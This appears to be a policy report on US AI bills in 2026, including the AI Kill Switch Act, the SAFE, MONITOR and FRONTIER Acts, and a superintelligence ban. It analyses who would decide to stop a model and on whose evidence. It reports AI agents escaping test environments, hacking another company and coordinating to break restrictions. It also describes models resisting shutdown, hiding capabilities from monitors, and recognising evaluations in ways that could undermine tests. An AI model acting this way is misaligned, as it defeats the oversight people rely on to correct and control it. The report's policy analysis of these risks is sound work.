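| Time to deliberate | Not met: officials had about a day before the order |

A law passed before the next emergency could improve two of these scores. Congress could choose fact-finders whom both parties trust, without knowing for certain which company they would act against. It could still make a good guess, because so few companies build models this capable.

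## AI bills before Congress: who would decide, and on whose evidence

In June the Commerce Department used an export rule against Anthropic because Congress had never passed a general law for stopping a dangerous AI system. Five bills would change that, four of them written after the June order. Under each bill, a cabinet department would decide whether to stop a model. None would have an independent commission prepare that decision, as commissions did for base closures.

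### What would trigger the kill switch

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the most direct of the five. Their *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the secretary of homeland security act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. An AI system can cause one in four ways:

- It interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
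- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

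Only the rule about deaths and damage sets a minimum harm. A coding assistant that deletes files its user told it to keep has arguably pursued an unintended goal, and the definition doesn't exclude incidents this small. The secretary's order must be proportionate to the incident, so deleted files should not lead to a shutdown. But a secretary who wanted to put pressure on a particular company could easily find an incident that qualifies.

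In other ways the triggers are too narrow for an emergency. The incident must already have happened, so evidence that a model could help terrorists make a weapon would not be enough. An attack carried out with the model's help might count, because the developer did not intend that help, but only after it had caused ten deaths or $100 million of damage. On the public evidence, the bill would not have authorised the June order, because Amazon's researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards only in their own tests and nobody had shown that the model had harmed anyone.

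All four triggers also exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. The exclusion makes sense because companies might stop looking for dangerous behaviour if each discovery could bring a shutdown order. But it could also rule out the incident that made the bill seem urgent. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the bill came out days after an OpenAI agent had broken out of its test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI said this happened during an internal evaluation of its models' hacking skills.

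The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an environment is arguably not controlled if an agent has escaped from it. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covered the whole episode. Congress could close this gap by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

### Which companies the bill covers

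The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that protects computer networks. The bill would initially cover companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. CISA would update these definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. Roll Call reports that the agency would also decide which incidents the bill covers, but the bill's text does not let it change the four triggers.

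The revenue threshold could miss a new company with a powerful model and few customers. CISA could lower the threshold, but it would then be changing which companies it can shut down. The Pentagon also wrote its own criteria for closing bases, but Congress could reject them before anyone applied them.

Covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down completely. CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving its users to an earlier version. An order in June to disable only Fable 5's cybersecurity features might have dealt with the reported danger without cutting off every customer.

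None of the listed measures would stop a training run. The secretary may order any proportionate action, which might include a training halt, but a company could argue that Congress meant to allow only the kinds of action it listed.

### What happens after an order

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal, so a company could have its request refused without learning why. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Towns that lost bases had less recourse than this after *Dalton v. Specter*.

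Congress would get a report describing the incident, the order and the company, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not provide for a vote. The order has no expiry date, so if the secretary and the courts left it in place, Congress could lift it only by passing a law. The president could veto that law, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each house. Opponents of a base-closure list also needed two-thirds to override a veto, but they had a special procedure for bringing their objection to a vote. Rasser proposes that a temporary order lapse unless the agency justifies it in writing within 30 days, and this rule would be simple to add to the bill.

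Under the bill, a company could face fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million a day for breaking other rules. The larger fine comes to $7.3 billion a year, so it alone might not make a company obey if the company earned more than that from a model. The secretary must also offer a hearing before imposing a fine, which takes time. In an urgent case, the stronger threat would be a court order, which the attorney general could seek as soon as a violation seemed likely.

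The bill was introduced in the House on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9917. Two weeks later, in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu argued that Congress could not wait because models were already hacking other companies.

### Four other bills

The other bills would have someone examine a model before its release, so the government need not wait for an incident. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and give the government the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

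The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Its regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight. Jacobs describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The commerce secretary would get that power almost immediately, according to Hashim and colleagues, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the secretary could issue emergency orders before the evaluators who should supply the evidence for them were in place.

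Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would leave the testing to independent verification organisations.

The oldest of the five is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, by Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. According to the security company ObjectSecurity, developers could not deploy an advanced system without complying with the programme, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for later decisions. As introduced in the Senate, it would give the energy secretary 360 days to recommend a permanent oversight system. The programme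 would also develop options, including nationalisation, for handling AI far beyond human ability.

| Bill | Who decides | On what trigger | What happens by default | What Congress can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary, through CISA | An incident outside testing | The model runs until the secretary issues an order, which then has no end date | It gets a report and could lift an order by passing a law |
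| SAFE AI Act | Commerce secretary | A model seems unacceptably dangerous before release, or poses a serious and immediate danger | Release goes ahead after testing unless the secretary blocks it | It could reverse a decision by passing a law |
| MONITOR Act | Regulator in the Commerce Department | A company wants to release an advanced model | The model stays off the market until the regulator approves it | It could reverse a decision by passing a law |
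| Revised FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | A model is dangerous enough to block | Release goes ahead unless the department blocks it | It could reverse a decision by passing a law |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | A company wants to deploy an advanced system | No deployment unless the company complies with the testing programme | It decides whether to adopt the permanent system that the secretary recommends |

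In their comparison, Hashim and colleagues mention no special vote in Congress on decisions under the SAFE, MONITOR or FRONTIER Acts. Without such a vote, Congress could overturn a decision only by passing an ordinary law, which the president could veto.

The MONITOR Act's default resembles the one that protected base-closure lists. Closures went ahead if Congress delayed, and a model would stay off the market if the regulator delayed. That suits unreleased models, because the regulator can take months to review the evidence without exposing the public to the danger. But it also makes it easier for an administration to target a company, since it could leave the company's application unanswered without accusing it of anything. Requiring approval before release also does nothing about a model that turns out to be dangerous afterward, when an emergency order would be most urgent.

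### How far the bills have got

None of the five had become law by early December 2026. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Solender (2026) recounts in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their bill at about the same time. But House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the November elections.

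The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft on December 4, and the MONITOR Act was only days old. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the original FRONTIER Act on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The original would have overridden some state AI laws. Trahan's revised version would not override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

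Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then take control of Congress, which may help the bills whose main sponsors are Democrats. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the SAFE AI Act was the only one of Hashim and colleagues' three bills with a Republican sponsor.

### A commission without a guaranteed vote

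Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, have proposed an AI commission in their *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026*. The commission would recommend laws on AI's effects on jobs, education, taxes and industry, but it would not judge whether a model is dangerous.

The leaders of the two parties in each house would choose the ten voting members, and four deputy cabinet secretaries would serve as nonvoting members. The final report would be due 13 months after enactment and would go to 12 congressional committees and four cabinet secretaries. The secretaries would then have 60 days to send the committees their assessments.

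The bill would not require any committee to consider the commission's recommendations or either house to vote on them, and the commission would close 120 days after submitting its report. The recommendations would have no effect unless Congress acted on them, whereas a base-closure list took effect if Congress did nothing. The bill has been with the Senate Commerce Committee since March 11, 2026.

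Its rules on membership would still help an AI emergency commission. The Senate would not have to confirm members, so a committee could not block the commission by declining to hold hearings, as one did with the commission on veterans' hospitals. After the first 45 days, a majority of sitting members could conduct business, so vacancies would be less disruptive. Congressional leaders could not appoint anyone with a financial interest in the commission's work. On AI, this rule would exclude many of the people who know the technology best, because they work for AI companies or own shares in them.

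Congress could not itself appoint the members of a commission that issued binding orders. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that officials whom Congress appoints may investigate and advise but may not enforce the law. The president would have to appoint the commissioners, as under the 1990 base-closure law, or issue the orders on their advice.

### Who could do the auditors' work

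A secretary or a commission would need people who can determine what a model can do. The base-closure commissions had Pentagon analysts, who knew the bases, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which checked the analysts' work and answered to Congress.

The US government's closest equivalent to the Pentagon's analysts is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. It is part of the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary created it, and it has no basis in statute, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A secretary who disliked its findings could therefore reorganise it without asking Congress.

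Obernolte and Trahan tried to strengthen the centre in June with the Great American AI Act, a forerunner of the FRONTIER Act. A news story carried by ArcaMax reports that the draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre and helped it hire experts. But the commerce secretary would have appointed its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The money would have improved the centre's staffing without making it more independent of the department that issued the June order.

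A Commerce official credited the centre with the analysis behind the June order, but the department never published an evaluation that outsiders could check.

The centre's access to companies also seems limited. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a bill that would direct the centre to track how well AI systems can develop their own successors, to give the government "the visibility it needs". The evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would have much better access because they would work inside the companies. But they would work for the executive branch, so Congress would need someone else to check their findings.

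GAO already has that role with military bases. The original FRONTIER Act would have had it report every year on whether AI auditors remained independent, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on an online forum. GAO is probably the best choice for judging whether evaluators followed the rules, because it doesn't answer to the president or depend on AI companies for business. It would need many more technical experts before it could repeat the evaluators' tests.

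The UK government's AI Security Institute could offer a second opinion. It tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released the model, so it can get early access. A US administration that wanted to punish a company would also find the institute harder to influence than a US agency. But Congress can't set the institute's criteria or require its staff to testify, and legislators might be reluctant to shut down an American company's product on a foreign government's evidence.

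### Outside evaluators and who pays them

Private evaluators are the other possibility. Schiff wants "truly independent monitors" in every AI company (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). The original FRONTIER Act shows in detail how such a system might work. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Each large developer would have to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor every year to check that it was following the plan.

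Such an auditor could approve a company that was faithfully following a useless plan. The bill therefore added a second check for the largest developers. The FAI, a policy group that supports the bill, says licensed verification organisations would judge whether each plan was good enough to reduce catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would step in only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, it could then suspend or restrict the model's development as well as its use, so the power would extend to training runs.

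Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, likes that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable. This threat should discourage careless work, but it might also make verifiers reluctant to contradict the department that controls their licences, especially after the department has issued an order.

Evaluators also face pressure from the companies that pay them. Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill, which would let AI companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would still have an incentive to be lenient, because a company could choose a more lenient evaluator the following year. The problem will soon matter in practice, because a White House task force has given frontier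 developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Congress could weaken that incentive by collecting fees from the companies and having GAO assign the evaluators.

Anthropic's draft would also limit what the government could do with the findings. The government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the draft would allow action before anyone was hurt, but the potential harm would have to be much larger. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

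Even an evaluator with no conflict of interest needs a reliable test. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework and found that the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations and outside audits depend on methods nobody has developed yet. The analysts who compared shipyards in 1995 also had to use judgement, but they agreed on the definition of a dry dock and could count how many the navy needed.

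### Companies hold most of the evidence

AI companies know far more about their models than anyone else. A coalition of advocacy groups told Senate leaders in September that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do". The groups asked for mandatory independent audits in their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI, 2026).

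The armed services also supplied the data on their own bases, and the navy's records were once too poor for the auditors to use. So evidence from an interested party does not rule out a commission. But the military's evidence was easier to trust because outsiders could check much of it. A town knew its own base and could rerun the Pentagon's cost model with better figures. Outsiders can't check a company's evidence about an unreleased AI model unless the company allows it.

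The Pentagon wanted to close bases, and its errors in 1995 mostly favoured closure. The towns that stood to lose their bases had good reason to look for those errors. An AI company wants to keep its model running, so its errors are likely to make the model look safer than it is. Those errors would harm the general public, who have no data of their own and usually don't know that anything is wrong.

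The Kill Switch Act would only partly correct this imbalance. Companies would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and the secretary could demand documents and testimony. But 15 days is a long time in an emergency, given that Anthropic's models were offline for only 18 days in June. The bill would also exempt from freedom-of-information requests any nonpublic information that companies submit. Some of that information would help attackers, but the exemption would cover all of it, so outsiders could not check the evidence as towns did with base closures.

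Distrust of the companies extends well beyond groups that work on AI. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies were among the signatories of the September letter, who wrote that AI companies have "broken the public trust time and again". The signatories were asking for regulation, so their letter is not evidence of what most people think. A poll published in Hashim and colleagues' newsletter found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown. These voters may still believe a company's test results, but a commission that relied on those results alone would probably struggle to convince them.

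### Models that recognise tests

An AI model might behave differently when it detects signs of a test, whereas an air base has the same runways whether or not auditors are visiting. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

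This could greatly reduce what a good test result is worth. Suppose that testers run 1,000 independent cases and find no misbehaviour. The highest rate of misbehaviour, *r*, that is still plausible at the usual 95 percent confidence level satisfies

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

where *n* is the number of informative cases. If all 1,000 are informative, *r* is about 0.3 percent. But if the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and suspects one in 96 percent of cases, only 40 cases are informative. The limit then rises to about 7 percent. Even a model that misbehaved in 2 percent of real tasks could cause a disaster within hours, and with 40 informative cases the testers would have had about a 45 percent chance of finding nothing.

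That is the worst case, and the institute's figure does not show that it applies. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and even a model that does believe it may not behave any differently. The suspicion was also correct, since the institute was testing the model. The figure also doesn't measure how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If it does so as often with real customers, its good behaviour in tests should mostly carry over.

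Suspicion can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that treats a test as having no real consequences might take risks there that it would avoid elsewhere, and a commission could shut it down on that evidence.

Better evidence would come from records of what a model does in real use, or from tests that reproduce real tasks so closely that the model cannot distinguish them from real use. The companies hold those records, so a commission would need a legal right to see them. The Kill Switch Act avoids the problem by excluding what happens in tests, but the government would then have to wait for a real incident before acting.

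### Scoring the six conditions

| Condition | AI Kill Switch Act | SAFE, MONITOR and revised FRONTIER Acts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed goal | Partly met: it has a sponsor from each party, but Congress has not voted on it | Partly met: they share a basic design, but only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor |
| Narrow losses and shared gains | Partly met: an order would name one company, but its customers would also lose access | Partly met: the rules would fall on a few developers, but blocking a model would also affect customers |
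| Losers not known in advance | Not met: the revenue and computing thresholds point to a handful of companies | Not met: few companies build frontier models |
| Trusted fact-finders | Not met: one secretary decides, with no outside check before the order | Partly met: evaluators would be in place before an emergency, but they would depend on the Commerce Department or possibly on the companies |
| Narrow and comparable choices | Partly met: each order concerns one company, but three of the four triggers set no minimum harm | Partly met: evaluators could give several models the same tests, but tests for the worst dangers are not ready |
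| Time to deliberate | Not met: the order comes first and the appeal afterwards | Partly met: there is time before a release, but not when a model in use becomes dangerous |

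## Proposals to pause advanced AI: a danger on which lawmakers disagree

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants Congress to halt work on the most advanced AI until a new government department has written rules for it. On December 2, 2026, he told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can formally declare one, so the speech had no legal effect.

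A general pause is a harder test of the base-closure procedure than the bills that would let a cabinet secretary stop a single model. Members of Congress can support those bills if they believe only that some model may one day be too dangerous to run, but supporting a pause requires believing that AI is already close enough to disaster to justify stopping several companies' work at once.

### What the bill would stop, and for how long

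Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23. It would permanently ban anyone from building or deploying superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar's outline, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also counted systems that only match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", a definition that might cover models already on sale.

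Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions. Stan describes the last only as a warning sign, so it is unclear how strict this part of the bill would be.

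The temporary pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computational operations, a tenth of the threshold for a frontier model in the original FRONTIER Act. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and its approval before each public release. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

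Congress would therefore order the pause, and the department would in effect decide when it ended. A board of experts would advise the department, but no independent commission would examine the evidence first. Vacancies stopped the veterans' hospital commission, but vacancies at the AI department would leave the pause in force. A president who wanted companies to resume work would have to fill the posts quickly, and senators who supported the pause could delay confirming the new secretary.

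The bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. He is set to chair a different committee, which will let him hold hearings on AI but not bring his own bill to a vote.

Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill. One, the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. But the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants Congress to confront the same danger, withheld its endorsement and called for "a more measured approach". People may oppose the pause because they doubt that the danger is real, that it is near, or that a pause would reduce it.

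### Whether the danger is real

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that he also said the danger does not come from present models. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Fortune (2026).

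Hubinger knows far more about Anthropic's models than most outsiders. But his figure is a judgement that nobody can check against past cases. People who fear AI are also more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so the worry inside safety teams partly reflects who joins them.

Equally distinguished experts disagree widely about the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for the research behind modern AI. Hinton has put the chance at 10 to 20 percent and Bengio at about 20 percent, while LeCun has put it below 0.01 percent. A difference in expertise can't explain this gap. LeCun argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, that current language models are not intelligent in any meaningful sense, and that developers will build firm safeguards into later systems.

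A larger survey suggests Hubinger's view is common among researchers, though far from universal. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, 38 to 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Yet 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. They answered in 2023, and advances since then may have changed many of their views.

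About two in three Americans also saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to a Politico poll reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). But "moderate" has no fixed meaning. One person might use it for a 2 percent chance and another for a 30 percent chance, and those two could reasonably disagree about a pause.

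Sanders bases his case partly on recent incidents. His office's September announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI that got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. This is good evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of their systems, but weaker evidence that a future system could destroy humanity, since that would take much greater abilities and people would presumably try to stop it.

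### Whether the danger is near

Someone may accept that the danger is real but think it too distant to justify a pause now. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, and Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of this decade. The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected slower progress on average, giving a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047.

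In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a position between these warnings and a defence of the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume this will lead to superintelligence.

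Their view gives lawmakers a reason to spend the coming years preparing. Kapoor and his co-authors urge institutional reform and call society's resilience, its ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Supporters of a pause could reply that resilience takes years to build and that a pause would provide that time. They could also argue that if AI starts to improve itself quickly, the signs may come too late for Congress to act.

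Recent events have not settled the question of timing. In his December speech, Sanders cited outages that had disrupted banks, air travel and email, and said they might be the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns. The Trump administration said the outages were not major coordinated cyberattacks. Even if AI caused some of them, an attack that people carry out with AI tools is weak evidence of when an AI system could escape human control.

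### Whether a pause would reduce the danger

Sanders argues that companies should not make their systems more powerful while their own leaders say they are losing control of them. In his announcement, he points out that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have each pledged to stop or delay work if their models became too dangerous to handle. He thinks they have done nothing meaningful to back up those pledges, and under a legal pause the decision would no longer be theirs.

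The most common objection concerns China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes the danger much more seriously but has a similar concern. He would be open to a verifiable pause if it were "truly global" and included China, which he thinks unlikely, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Without such a pause, he wants democracies to regulate the pace of their own companies' AI development and limit China's access to chips. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the American pause would take effect without them.

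Amodei's position shows that someone can warn about AI without endorsing a pause. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) lists Amodei, Elon Musk and Meta's Alexandr Wang among the experts whose warnings Sanders planned to highlight in his speech. Researchers in the 2023 survey also widely agreed that work on reducing AI's risks deserved more priority, but disagreed about whether slower progress would be better for humanity.

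The limit on computing power is another weakness, because companies could keep improving systems that fall below it. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model trained just under the limit two years from now would be as capable as one trained today with nine times as much. The pause would slow progress, since companies could not combine better methods with larger training runs, but it would not stop it. A halt to development also would not withdraw models already in use, though the ban on precursor characteristics might cover some of them.

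### Disagreement within the parties

Congress has never voted on Sanders's bill, so the only evidence of how members would divide is what they have said. The positions below come mainly from Newsweek and from Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz's remark, made within about two days of Coxon's resignation, comes from Fortune (2026).

| Member | On the danger | On what to do |
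|---|---|---|
| Sen. Elissa Slotkin, Democrat | Compares AI to nuclear power, a new and dangerous technology | Pause advanced AI and create a joint committee of both houses on AI safety |
| Rep. George Whitesides, Democrat | Thinks Americans are right to be concerned | Pass targeted rules, because choosing between a ban and nothing is "a false choice" |
| Sen. Ted Cruz, Republican | Called it "scary as hell" | Work on a Senate bill, if both parties can agree |
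| Sen. Josh Hawley, Republican | Wants tests for loss of control | Turn the government's informal testing into a formal programme |
| Sen. Thom Tillis, Republican | Rejects the claim that it is a hoax | Let the industry regulate itself first, then write some of its rules into law |
| Speaker Mike Johnson, Republican | Thinks warnings that AI will wipe out humanity are overstated | Let companies slow down if they want to, with no moratorium |

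Party seems to predict views about a pause better than views about the danger, though a few prominent members are not a representative sample. Three of these four Republicans take the danger seriously, and none of them supports a pause. The Democrats are divided over a pause.

President Trump softened his statements about AI during the autumn but continued to oppose strict rules. On September 14 he called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The following week he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. In October he created an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) that by early November he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the country far behind China. On November 19 he told foreign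 leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. But he added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

The president's view matters because Congress would have to pass an enabling law, which Trump could veto. The presidents who signed the base-closure laws wanted to close bases, so supporters of those laws did not face this obstacle.

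Voters appear less divided by party than their leaders. An AP-NORC poll published in October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64 percent of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8 percent said AI was developing too slowly. But people who think AI is developing too fast may want to slow it down without stopping it completely.

### Why hiding the losers does not help

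Suppose a halt would impose a loss of 5 units on every district and, if the danger is real, avert a loss of 100 units in each. A member who puts the chance of that at 1 percent expects the halt to avert a loss of 1 unit, which leaves the district 4 units worse off. A member who puts it at 20 percent expects the halt to avert a loss of 20 units, for a net gain of 15. They would vote differently even if neither cared about local interests.

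The base-closure procedure dealt with disagreement over which districts would lose. In the earlier example of the surplus bases, members agreed about the savings, so voting before anyone knew the list gave every district the same expected gain of 7. When a halt takes 5 from every district, there are no particular losers to conceal. The two members disagree about the danger, so they still expect −4 and +15.

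The result is the same if the cost falls on ten districts at 50 each, as long as nobody knows which ten. Each district's expected loss is then 5. Hiding which districts will lose could even reduce the votes for the halt. A doubter whose district was sure to lose nothing would expect a gain of 1 and might vote yes, but would vote no if the district had a one-in-ten chance of losing 50.

The disputes about timing and effectiveness can enter the same calculation. Let *r* be the chance that the danger is real, *n* the chance that, if real, it is near enough for a pause now to matter, and *e* the share of the loss that the pause would then avert. The expected gain is

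100 × *r* × *n* × *e* − 5

| Member's view | *r* | *n* | *e* | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the whole case for a pause | 20% | 100% | 100% | +15 |
| Doubts that the danger is real | 1% | 100% | 100% | −4 |
| Thinks it is probably distant | 20% | 20% | 100% | −1 |
| Thinks a pause would avert little of it | 20% | 100% | 20% | −1 |

Three of these members would vote no, though two of them believe in the danger as firmly as the supporter does. More evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe might persuade the doubter, but the other two would need evidence about when one might happen or what a pause can achieve.

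Sanders's answer does not depend on a high estimate of the danger. He told the Senate that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but that he would "rather be safe than sorry". In the example, a halt that causes a loss of 5 to prevent a possible loss of 100 is worthwhile if the chance of the larger loss is above 5 percent. If the possible loss is 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.5 percent. At LeCun's upper limit of 0.01 percent, the possible loss would have to exceed 50,000 to justify the halt. Some people would say human extinction is at least that bad. But anyone who gives so much weight to small chances must also count the small chance that a pause leads to disaster, for instance by letting a hostile government build superintelligence first.

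Congress also decides by majority vote, so a halt can fail even when members' average estimate of the danger is high enough to justify it. If 60 members put the danger at 1 percent and 40 put it at 20 percent, the average is 8.6 percent. That would justify the halt in the example, but the halt would lose by 60 votes to 40.

Base closures raised a milder form of the same problem. When the Senate put off new rounds in 1997 to wait for better figures on savings, some senators may have wanted an excuse to protect their bases. But the procedure had no way to resolve the doubts of members who sincerely questioned the benefit, even though they could look at the results of four earlier rounds. Lawmakers considering an AI pause would have no earlier pauses to study.

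### A vote on a narrower goal

Supporters of a commission can reasonably reply that Congress need not agree on a pause. In 1988 members agreed only that there were too many bases, and they let the commission decide how many to close and which ones. Congress could similarly agree that the government should be able to stop a model when independent experts find strong evidence of danger, and let a commission judge each case.

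Even a member who puts the danger at 1 percent could support this. Suppose that the commission recognises every real danger but also raises a false alarm in a fraction *f* of the cases where there is none. The member expects a gain of

0.01 × (100 − 5) − 0.99 × 5 × *f*

This is positive as long as *f* is below about 19 percent. If the commission missed half of the real dangers, the limit would fall to about 10 percent. The member who puts the danger at 20 percent would gain at any rate of false alarms. The two no longer need to agree about the danger if both trust the commission not to stop safe models too often. Someone who puts the danger at 0.01 percent would accept a false alarm in only about one case in 500, so the narrower goal would not persuade everyone.

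Public support for this kind of goal looks very broad. Newsweek reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans said the country should set safety guardrails for AI. In the same poll, 74 percent said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies, which suggests that many would not be satisfied with voluntary measures. But "guardrails" can mean anything from a published safety plan to a power to shut down a model, and people who support guardrails may disagree once a bill specifies who can order a shutdown and who bears the cost.

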